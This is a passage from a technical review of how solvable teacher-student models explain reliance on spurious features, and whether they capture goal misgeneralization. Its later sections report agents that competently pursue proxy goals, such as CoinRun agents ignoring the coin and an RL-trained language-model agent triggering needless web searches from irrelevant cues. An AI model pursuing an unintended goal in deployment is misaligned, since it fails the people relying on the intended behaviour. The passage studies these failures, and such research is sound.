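Upweighting fails because the logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin by which an example is correct. A weight of nine therefore adds only log 9, or about 2.2, to an example's margin, and this addition becomes negligible as margins grow during training. If the loss instead falls like one over the margin, a weight of nine keeps an upweighted example's margin about three times as large as that of an unweighted one. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes such polynomial losses and reports that they consistently outperformed reweighted cross-entropy (the usual logistic loss) on CelebA and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

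Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, put the weights into the labels instead, so the student has to output a larger number for an exception than for a majority example. For core and spurious features of equal strength, they proved upper and lower bounds in which a group's error falls exponentially with α × n_group, where α depends on the weights and n_group is the number of examples in the group. With 190 majority examples and 10 exceptions, this product is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the exceptions under equal weights. If the target outputs are inversely proportional to group size, it is 9.5 for both. The weights reduce error on the exceptions only by increasing it on the majority, and in simulations any further weight made the majority the worst group. A ridge penalty changes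 only the constants in their bounds, though it did lower the worst-group error in simulations.

Evidence from trained networks fits the memorization account. According to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a small set of neurons is critical to a network's training accuracy on minority examples but has little effect on majority examples. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing the classes by upweighting or repeating examples eventually caused worst-group accuracy to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class.

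The number of constraints does not fully explain how much a network relies on a spurious feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) made two copies of each image, one where the spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it did not, and duplicated only the first kind. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the final max-margin classifier should stay the same. Yet with the duplicates, networks trained by gradient descent relied more on the spurious feature, presumably because training stops long before it reaches that classifier.

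### Does a larger model do worse?

Sagawa and colleagues found that size does harm under reweighted training. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training, the usual choice when nobody has labelled the groups. They varied the depth and width of several image and language networks and found no case where a larger network did clearly worse on the worst group. Larger pre-trained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pre-trained network with a 152-layer one lowered the worst-group error by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, so the benefit may come from pre-training, perhaps because it makes core features such as a bird's shape easier to use. When group labels are available, Pham and colleagues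 still recommend a method that uses them.

The effect of over-parameterization on a minority group's error depends on the model. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, calculated the exact high-dimensional error of a regression with two groups that have different teachers but the same input distribution. For random-feature students, they report that over-parameterization always reduces the minority's error, and they proved that subsampling the majority reduces it further. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' result, because no feature in this model reveals the group, so the student has no spurious feature to exploit. But Maity and colleagues had first analysed a plain linear student, in which the minority's error grew with over-parameterization when the labels had little noise. They changed models because this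 result did not match experiments with deep networks. The effect of size in a solvable model therefore needs to be tested in real networks before it is assumed to hold there.

### A core feature that is exact but hard to learn

Sagawa and colleagues warned that their model assumes a noisy core feature, and suggested that a student might also neglect an accurate one if using it required large weights. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) examines such a case. Its core feature is fully predictive but small, while the spurious feature is five times larger and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. A linear student first used the spurious feature, then shifted to the core one, which it needed for the remaining 10%. When each example also had its own noise, the student memorized the remaining 10% instead of shifting to the core feature.

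Bayat and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no group labels. An auxiliary model predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example, and the main model's loss then gives more weight to the examples the auxiliary model gets wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reported that rebalancing with inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is most of the gain from using true group labels (85.8%).

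### Which causes more data removes

A trained model can put weight on a spurious feature because of shrinkage, too few counterexamples, or a core feature that is noisy or hard to learn. These causes often occur together, but more data affects them differently.

Shrinkage disappears with more data only if the penalty also falls. With a fixed penalty of 1 on the average loss, the spurious weight in the two-feature example is 0.282 even with unlimited data. The hidden penalty of a random-feature student does fall, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. In the two-feature example, reducing the effective penalty from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the spurious weight from 0.154 to 0.022.

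Even without a penalty, a shortage of counterexamples can matter, because a student needs inputs where the features disagree to tell them apart. With label noise of variance 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, the spurious weight is zero on average, but its standard error is about 0.11 with 100 examples and about 0.011 with 10,000. If the correlation is perfect, more data from the same source doesn't help, because every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits equally well.

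For a student that memorizes and has a noisy core feature, the share of counterexamples matters more than their number. The student has to memorize the training examples that its rule gets wrong. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of these examples for both the spurious rule and the core rule, so the rule that requires less memorization stays the same. Collecting only counterexamples or discarding majority examples changes how much memorization one rule requires relative to the other.

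More data does not remove the effect of noise in the core feature either. In the noisy version of the two-feature example, the spurious weight is still 0.756 with unlimited data. Reducing the variance of the measurement noise from 1 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.310, and removing the correlation from the training data lowers it to zero.

More data can help when the core feature is exact and its only drawback is that it requires a large weight. The norm of that weight does not depend on the number of examples, while the norm needed for memorization grows with every new exception, so with enough data, using the core feature requires the smaller norm. This assumes that the capacity to memorize stays fixed. In Bayat and colleagues' theorem, the number of example-specific features can grow with the dataset, and the student then still relies on the spurious feature.

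## When spurious features are learned during training, and whether they are unlearned

Most of the results so far describe a student at the end of training. But training often stops early, and a student may rely on a spurious feature much more at some times than at others. Jain and colleagues calculated how this reliance changes during training in the teacher-mixture model. To study spurious correlations, they gave the two groups the same size, variance and teacher. Group membership is the spurious feature in this setup, since it predicts many of the labels.

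### Two learning speeds

The student predicts w·x/√d, and online gradient descent reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the label y, which is +1 or −1. Each new example changes the weights by

(η/√d) × (y − w·x/√d) × x,

where η sets the step size (it is twice the learning rate in the paper's notation).

Multiplying this change by v/d gives the change in M = w·v/d, the student's overlap with the shift vector v. On average, the prediction w·x/√d times the input's component v·x/√d equals (V + Δ) × M. Here V = |v|²/d is the squared length of the shift, which comes from the distance between the group centres, and Δ is the variance within the groups. If time t counts examples per dimension, the result is

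dM/dt = η × [A − (V + Δ) × M],

where A is the average of y × v·x/√d and measures how well the shift direction predicts the label. A student that starts with zero weights therefore follows

M(t) = M∞ × (1 − e^(−η(V+Δ)t)), with M∞ = A/(V + Δ).

The same steps work for the part of the teacher at right angles to the shift. The group centres do not differ in this direction, so V drops out, and the student's weight approaches its final value as 1 − e^(−ηΔt). The two timescales, after which 63% of the change is complete, are

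- 1/(η(V + Δ)) for the shift vector;
- 1/(ηΔ) for the rest of the teacher.

If the groups have different variances, Δ is the average of those variances, weighted by group size. The inputs vary more in the direction of the shift, so the student learns the shift faster and ridge regression shrinks it less.

Jain and colleagues give an example with V = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, where group membership alone predicts 90% of the labels. The timescale is then 0.124 examples per dimension for the shift and 20 for the teacher, or 124 and 20,000 examples with 1,000 dimensions.

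| Examples per dimension | Final shift weight reached | Final weight on the rest of the teacher reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 63% |
| 60 | 100% | 95% |

### The shift weight does not shrink

Jain and colleagues call the effect of the spurious correlation transient because the student first points almost exactly along the shift vector and later almost exactly along the teacher. But M(t) never falls, and the student turns away from the shift only because its other weights keep growing. In the example, the final weight is 0.20 along the shift and 1.10 along the rest of the teacher. The weight along the rest of the teacher becomes the larger of the two after about 4 examples per dimension.

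The angle between student and teacher also makes the final student look better than it is. The cosine of this angle ends at 0.97, but the two groups lie so far apart that even a small weight along the shift has a large effect. Group membership moves the student's output by ±0.80, while the rest of the teacher's direction typically moves it by only 0.35. By the model's formulas, the final student still misclassifies about 86% of the examples that break the correlation. Its overall error is 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% error of a student that uses only the group.

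This remaining reliance comes from the squared loss, which penalizes an output of 2 for a label of 1 as much as an output of 0. A linear student cannot output exactly +1 or −1 everywhere, and the student that minimizes this loss relies on the group more than the teacher does. With the logistic loss and unlimited data, the student should eventually align with the teacher's direction, the only one that makes no errors.

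### Why the favoured group can change

The same equations describe how accuracy differs between groups during training. Suppose both groups have their centre at the origin, so that there is no shift, and their teachers are similar but not identical. The squared loss on group c is then

1 − 2 × √(2Δ_c/π) × R_c + Δ_c × Q,

where R_c is the student's overlap with the group's teacher and Q is the student's squared norm. Early in training Q is tiny and the two overlaps are nearly equal, so the loss falls fastest in the group with the larger variance. In the end, the student aligns better with the teacher of the group for which share × √variance is larger. With a small enough learning rate, that group also has the lower final loss.

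If one group has the larger variance and the other is much more common, the two loss curves can cross. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the majority makes up 80% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, the minority has a variance of 1, the teachers' overlap is 0.9, and η is 0.1. Their formulas give these losses:

| Examples per dimension | Loss on the majority | Loss on the minority |
|---|---|---|
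| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| End of training | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The minority's loss rises late in training because the student's weights become too large for that group. For a group of variance Δ_c, the best squared norm of the weights is 2/(πΔ_c), which is 0.64 for the minority and 6.4 for the majority. The student's squared norm is 1.6 at the end of training.

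Despite this crossing, the student in the example classifies the majority more accurately throughout training. When training starts from zero and there is no shift, the ratio of the two overlaps stays constant, so the same group always has the smaller angle to its teacher and the lower error rate. The majority's error rate falls from 14.3% after 10 examples per dimension to 7.7% at the end, while the minority's falls from 15.1% to 9.2%. Any evidence that accuracies can cross must come from other settings.

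### Three phases and a double crossing

When there is a shift between the groups, the student goes through an earlier phase in which it learns to predict the label from the group. This helps groups whose labels are mostly of one kind. Both groups benefit if their majority labels are opposite. If they have the same majority label, only one can benefit, usually the larger group or the one with the more uneven labels.

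In an example with V = 100, 67% of the labels in group + and 56% of those in group − are positive. Group + makes up 75% of the data, so the student learns to give it positive outputs and group − negative ones. By the end of this phase, the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.90 on group + but risen to about 1.11 on group −. This phase has a timescale of only 0.33 examples per dimension, compared with 167 for learning the teachers.

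Group −, which has the larger variance, then overtakes group +. Late in training, group + regains the lead because it is much more common. The curves cross twice, giving three phases. The first depends mainly on the label balance within the groups, the second on their variances, and the third on their sizes.

A larger learning rate adds more error to the group with the larger variance, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours that group because it keeps the student's norm small. When Jain and colleagues trained two-layer networks on synthetic data with a weight decay of 0.1, the group with the larger variance had the lower loss at the end. Without weight decay, these networks showed the double crossing in both their error rates and their losses. The double crossing also appeared with the Adam optimizer and in networks of different depths and widths.

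### Tests on digits and photographs

To test the theory on images, Jain and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units to detect whether MNIST digits had been rotated. Digits from 0 to 4 formed one group and those from 5 to 9 the other, each with its own rotation angle. They set each group's variance by adjusting image brightness, its size by subsampling, and its label balance by changing the probability of rotation. When the brighter group made up only 10% of the data, the network did better on it at first and on the other group later. Uneven labels added another early phase, so the group on which the network did better changed twice, as the theory predicted.

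In the CIFAR10 experiments, each group contained four classes of photographs, two of them labelled positive. The darker group needed a larger share of the data to reach the same final loss as the brighter one. When the darkest classes were in a group that made up 80% of the data, the network was again biased toward the bright group first and the dark group later. Changing the group shares made almost no difference for most of training, which supports the prediction that group size matters late in training.

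The CelebA test is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers took a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, added a final layer, and trained only that layer to predict one attribute while another attribute defined the groups. Accuracies crossed for several pairs of attributes, such as eyeglasses as the target and bags under the eyes as the group, but not for several others. Crossings therefore occur in realistic data, but the experiment does not establish how common they are.

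These experiments concern groups rather than the switch from a spurious feature to a core one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed that switch on coloured digits. Their network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. The network relied more on colour when the images contained random noise, even though the noise contained no information about the label, and less when the batches were smaller. Their theory likewise predicts that full-batch training favours the spurious feature and mini-batch training favours the core feature, but it assumes the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature.

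### Remedies that use early mistakes

Some remedies use the early phase of training to find the examples that break a spurious correlation. Just Train Twice, one of the most popular, trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This would work very well in the example with V = 16. After a few hundred examples in 1,000 dimensions, the student labels almost every input by its group, so its mistakes are the examples that break the correlation.

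The method is less reliable when the groups also differ in size and variance, and Jain and colleagues warn that the changing biases could confound it. In the example with a single crossing, upweighting high-loss examples after 30 examples per dimension would favour the majority, although the majority ends with the lower loss anyway. With a double crossing, the group that appears disadvantaged changes twice. Measuring group losses at several points in training is therefore safer, but it requires group labels for at least a validation set.

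*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) provides some theoretical support for using early training. It proves, only for networks that behave like kernel regression, that a sufficiently strong and frequent spurious feature is learned faster than the core feature during an initial period. The proof does not establish when to stop training the first network.

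### A core rule that no linear student can learn

In the teacher-mixture model, a linear student can represent both the spurious feature and the core rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core rule that requires a nonlinear network. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR (exclusive or) of the first two coordinates. It is positive when they differ, and neither coordinate alone gives any information about it. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

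The student is a two-layer network whose output is an average of terms a × max(0, w·x), one for each neuron. Online gradient descent with the logistic loss trains both layers at once, on a fresh batch at every step. Glasgow had shown earlier that, without the spurious feature, this kind of training learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples (d times a power of log d).

With the spurious feature, training goes through three stages:

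- In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight a.
- The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially, and the network soon predicts the label from x₃ alone.
- For the rest of training, the spurious weight grows more slowly, and the weights on the XOR directions hardly grow at all.

The spurious feature grows first because any neuron can lower the loss by increasing its weight on x₃ in the right direction, whereas to lower it through XOR, a neuron must already point partly along x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂. A random neuron in high dimension barely does. After the first stage, both weights grow by similar factors per step, but the initial push on the XOR weight is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms, or about 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

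LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples that follow the correlation and to 0 on those that break it. This holds even after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. They call such a correlation maximally strong, although some examples still break it. The theorem does not cover longer training.

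### Weaker correlations and separate subnetworks

If λ stays constant as d grows, the exceptions eventually stop the spurious weight from growing. Examples that follow the correlation push this weight up, and exceptions push it down. As the network becomes more confident, the upward push weakens and the downward push strengthens, until they balance when the output has size γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. The XOR weight keeps growing because both kinds of example push it up.

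LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the XOR weight then takes to overtake the spurious one. In a simplified model of a single neuron that starts at this balance, the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ. If it starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times, in units of 1/η training steps:

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Output at the balance (γ) | Time until XOR overtakes |
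|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 571 |

The wait is finite as long as some exceptions remain, but if there are few, it can easily be longer than a realistic training run. Discarding examples that follow the correlation raises λ and shortens the wait.

The evidence for a full network comes from simulations, and LaBonte and Muthukumar call it preliminary. With 100 dimensions, ten neurons and a sufficiently large λ, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500. The neurons split into two sets, one with large weights on XOR and the other on x₃. At large λ, networks of 50 neurons eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, even though training does not erase the spurious feature.

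This split matters for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on the assumption that the network has learned both features but weights them badly. If separate neurons represent the two features, the last layer can reduce the weight of the spurious neurons without damaging the others. At maximal correlation, retraining would recover little, because the network has barely learned XOR. The theory also gives a minimum training time for the first network in Just Train Twice. If training stops before the spurious weight has grown, the network's mistakes do not reliably identify the exceptions.

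Deeper networks may not separate the features as neatly as the XOR network does. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of the vision models it tested was responsible for learning the spurious feature or for losing the core one. Earlier layers contributed more to learning the spurious feature, and later layers more to losing the core one. The two features could still be held by separate sets of neurons that run through several layers, but retraining one layer may then work less well than it does in the XOR network.

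### When reliance lasts

Gradient starvation is an earlier explanation of why a network may never learn a second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. The loss multiplies the gradient by 0.5 when the output is zero, but by only 0.007 when the output is 5 in the correct direction. Once the network can use a spurious feature to classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the core feature.

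*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrated this with a two-layer network trained to classify points in a plane. When a small shift of the points made one coordinate enough to separate the classes, the network did not use the other. Longer training, a different optimizer and several kinds of regularization did not change the result.

The linear model of Jain and colleagues has no gradient starvation. With the squared loss, the equation for learning the rest of the teacher does not contain M, so learning the shift does not slow that learning. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network, the logistic loss couples the two features, and the core feature also starts at a disadvantage. The two models differ in both the core rule and the loss, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

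Even in the linear model, a strong enough correlation can make the student rely mainly on the group however long it trains. Suppose the teacher overlaps more with the shift, so that the group predicts 99% of the labels instead of 90%, and the other values from the first example are unchanged. The final weight on the rest of the teacher then falls from 1.10 to 0.17, below the weight of 0.24 along the shift. The difference in learning speeds makes early reliance on the group likely, but whether it lasts also depends on how many examples break the correlation.

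Still, a network can come to rely more on the core feature than the spurious one even if no training example breaks the correlation. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved this for a network with one linear term for a spurious feature and two squared terms that can represent XOR. Both features predict every label perfectly, yet the spurious feature's share of the network's internal signal tends to zero with unlimited training. The architecture causes this, because the linear term's weight grows in proportion to the accumulated gradient, while the squared terms grow exponentially with it. The spurious feature does not have this disadvantage in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, where its weight also grows exponentially at first.

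The change is also very slow. With the logistic loss, the total output grows like log t, where t is the training time, and the spurious part grows like log log t. Going from a thousand to a million steps doubles log t but raises log log t by only about 36%. A training run of ordinary length can therefore end while the network still relies heavily on the spurious feature, even though by the theorem this reliance would eventually become negligible.

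## Whether these models capture goal misgeneralization

A student that relies on a spurious feature gives wrong answers once the correlation breaks. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The two failures look alike, but whether the solvable models describe both depends on what counts as pursuing a goal.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by reinforcement, which means that training adjusts their actions to collect more reward. Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function R. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

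p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R),
p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d).

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger on average than p_device. If the device explanation fits better, the system has lost its capabilities.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on simulated paths through a grid. Some paths led toward where the goal had been during training, although it had since moved. For these, −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which favours the agent by a factor of about eight million. Other paths came from a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. For these, −log p was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, which favours the device. The calculation is feasible only in small environments, because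 it sums over every possible reward and every possible rule.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. The model need not represent a goal internally.

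One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables in an arithmetic expression and then computes the result. When the new expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked for the value of 6 before it answered. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

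### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

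The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels instead of at the end. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced misses further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible, so the coin probably influenced them a little.

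"Go to the end of the level" is only one description of what these agents learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or only moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though the reward was for the coin.

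### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The CoinRun experiments did not settle how many exceptions an agent must see. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In one maze, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In a third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, but training levels have so few keys that a mouse that aims only to collect keys does nearly as well.

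In the corner and key mazes, agents under ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, the threshold was about 1%. These thresholds are the best available comparison with the 2% in CoinRun, and they show that the share needed to prevent this varies between environments.

A theorem in the same paper shows why rare exceptions may not be enough. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale all returns (total rewards) to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any return within ε of the best, this agent is an acceptable outcome whenever α is no larger than ε. In deployment, where a share β of the levels distinguishes the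 goals and mistakes reduce the return by at least C on each, its average loss can exceed βC. For example, with 1% distinguishing levels in training, a tolerance of 2%, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8, the agent may look nearly perfect in training and then lose more than 0.76 in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that training will produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

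Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then observed the agents' choices in 276 new environments with two objects each. Nothing in training determined these choices, yet they were mostly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted like a chess rating, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Which feature becomes the goal therefore seems to depend on the network and the images.

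Language-model agents show a related failure. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that can search the web and run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. In each run, they attached an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag that looks like a web index number. They then put the cue on mathematics problems.

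With the web-index tag, the share of search calls on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Since the reward depended on the final answer, useless searches barely reduced the agent's reward. Another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, raised searches on the same problems by 9.5 points but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, so some cues do harm beyond triggering useless searches.

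Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems in training produced no comparable rise in Python calls. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, since accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training but accuracy on mathematics barely changed. When they swapped the cues, search-like cues paired with mathematics had no such effect, and code-like cues paired with factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Competence and a suitable cue both seem to matter, though the evidence for competence comes from comparing only two tools.

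### Five tests for a model of goal misgeneralization

The two definitions and these experiments suggest five conditions that a model must meet:

- Ambiguity: several rules fit the training data, at least nearly as well as the best one.
- Separation: the rules give different outputs in deployment.
- Wrong rule: training produces a student that follows an unintended rule.
- Retained ability: the student could follow the intended rule after little or no further training.
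- Directedness: the behaviour aims at an outcome over a sequence of actions.

Ambiguity and separation come from Langosco and colleagues, who consider it necessary that a proxy correlates with the reward in training and diverges from it later. Retained ability comes from Shah and colleagues. Directedness, the condition on which the definitions differ, comes from comparing agents with devices. Shah and colleagues accept a model that does some other task well, even if that task is to give a single answer.

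The results on covariate shift do not meet the requirement that the model stay capable under the shift. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, many rules fit the data equally well, and a test that varies the inputs in that direction separates them. But the student has no information about the teacher's weight in that direction, so its errors on that test reflect a loss of capability.

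The teacher-mixture model with two different teachers lacks the ambiguity that goal misgeneralization requires. The training data contain labelled examples of both rules, and no linear student fits both. The student is already less accurate on the minority during training, so its errors are visible before deployment.

Models of spurious correlations come closer to capturing goal misgeneralization. In the example by Jain and colleagues with widely separated groups, group membership predicts 90% of the labels. After one example per dimension, a student relies almost entirely on the group and is about 90% right. If the correlation reversed, so that the group predicted only 10% of the labels, the same student would be about 10% right. This is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the student looks as if it competently followed the wrong rule. But it has not yet learned the intended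 rule. Its weight on the rest of the teacher is only 5% of its final value, and it needs another 59 examples per dimension to reach 95%, compared with 60 for a new student.

The same student does better on this test at the end of training. It still misclassifies about 86% of the examples that break the correlation, so after a reversal it would classify only about 23% of examples correctly. But its weight on the rest of the teacher has finished growing. According to the model's formulas, lowering the weight along the shift from 0.20 to 0.11 would align the student exactly with the teacher and remove all its errors. Changing one number is quick compared with learning from scratch. However, tuning is always quick in models with only two or three weights, so retained ability means little in them.

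A network with separate subnetworks for the core and spurious features, as in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, may also capture goal misgeneralization, but only while the core neurons have learned their rule and the spurious ones still outweigh them. Before that, the network lacks the ability to apply the core rule, and afterwards it no longer follows the wrong rule.

None of these models shows directedness. Each student gives one output for one input, and the output does not affect the next input. Saying that the student aims to name the background instead of the object predicts nothing beyond the fixed rule "answer by the background". In CoinRun, the description "moves right" predicts more, because it covers levels with new obstacles and correctly predicts what happens at a wall that the agent could never pass before.

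Whether these models capture goal misgeneralization therefore depends on the definition. The late linear student and the divided XOR network are small but genuine cases under Shah and colleagues' definition, while no solvable model described so far meets that of Langosco and colleagues.

### The RL perceptron

A better candidate should come from statistical-physics work on learners that take actions. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns the perceptron into a model of reinforcement learning. Its co-authors include Sarao Mannelli, who worked on the teacher-mixture model, and Goldt, who worked on the equations for two-layer networks.

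In each episode, the student receives T random inputs and makes a choice of +1 or −1 on each. A teacher determines the correct choices, but the student never sees them. In the simplest version, it receives a reward at the end only if all T choices were correct. The weights then change by

(η/(T√d)) × G × (sum over the T steps of choice × input),

where G is 1 after a success and 0 otherwise. A success thus reinforces every choice in the episode. This is a simplified form of REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies (rules for choosing actions).

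The student's overlap R with the teacher and its squared norm Q again determine performance. The probability of one correct choice is P = 1 − arccos(R/√Q)/π, and the probability of a reward, which requires all T choices to be correct, is P^T. An untrained student guesses, so with T = 12 it succeeds on average once in 4,096 episodes. It succeeds in half of its episodes once P reaches 94.4%, which requires R/√Q to be about 0.985. Learning therefore has a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, which the ordinary perceptron lacks. In simulations with 900 dimensions, the expected reward closely followed the equations.

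The model also describes how the reward's design affects what the student learns. With T = 13, Patel and colleagues rewarded the student for n or more correct choices. A smaller n made early learning faster but lowered the final alignment, because successful episodes then contain wrong choices, which the update also reinforces. A similar trade-off appeared in the video game Bossfight, where agents with four lives learned faster than those with one, but those with one life eventually survived better.

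Penalties for failure have a similar drawback. They shorten the plateau, because the student also learns from unsuccessful episodes, but too large a penalty can trap the student at a poor alignment. Some combinations of reward and penalty produce two stable end points, and a student that starts from random weights almost always reaches the worse one.

The RL perceptron still fails several of the tests. It has one teacher, so there is no second rule for the student to follow. A lax reward produces a student that departs from the teacher, but this student scores well on the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues classify such cases as reward misspecification, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it in the new environment.

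The model comes closer on directedness, since reward depends on a whole sequence of choices. But those choices do not affect what the student sees next, so it cannot take a detour or give up something now to reach a better position later. The best choice at each step depends only on the current input, which makes an episode T separate classifications with a joint reward. Patel and colleagues leave states that depend on earlier actions to future work.

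Adding a second rule looks easier. The inputs could come from two clouds, as in the teacher-mixture model, with the correct choice correlated with the cloud. The student might then learn to choose according to the cloud, and changing the correlation would reveal this. Such a model could pass every test except directedness.

*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) also calculates how a policy develops. In its simplest case, the agent sees a state z and submits one number u. The return is

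−(a/2)u² − (g/2)(u − f(z))²,

where f(z) is the target action, g weights the distance from it, and a weights the cost of large actions. The best action is u = g × f(z)/(a + g), which falls short of the target whenever actions are costly. The agent learns the weights on highly variable state features fastest, as the student of Jain and colleagues does along the shift.

This case has a single action per episode, so it is no more directed than a classifier, but it serves as a baseline for more complex models. An agent that follows a moving target would be closer to directed than the RL perceptron. To represent goal misgeneralization, the model would also need a second target that coincides with the intended one in training and later diverges from it.

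### Transfer learning and optimal control

Teacher-student models of transfer learning train a student on one teacher and then on another. Although they seem promising because Brown and Young's agents kept earlier goals through later training, a student's failure on the second task is not goal misgeneralization if it has trained only on the first teacher. Such a student has received no feedback in favour of the second teacher's rule, which is the intended one.

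The versions with several tasks raise a different difficulty. Mignacco and Mori describe a model in which each teacher defines a task and the student has a separate output layer, or head, for each task, on top of shared hidden units. This student can retain several abilities at once. If it used the head for one task when its designers wanted it to perform another, the failure would closely resemble goal misgeneralization. However, this failure cannot occur in the model because the theorist picks the head.

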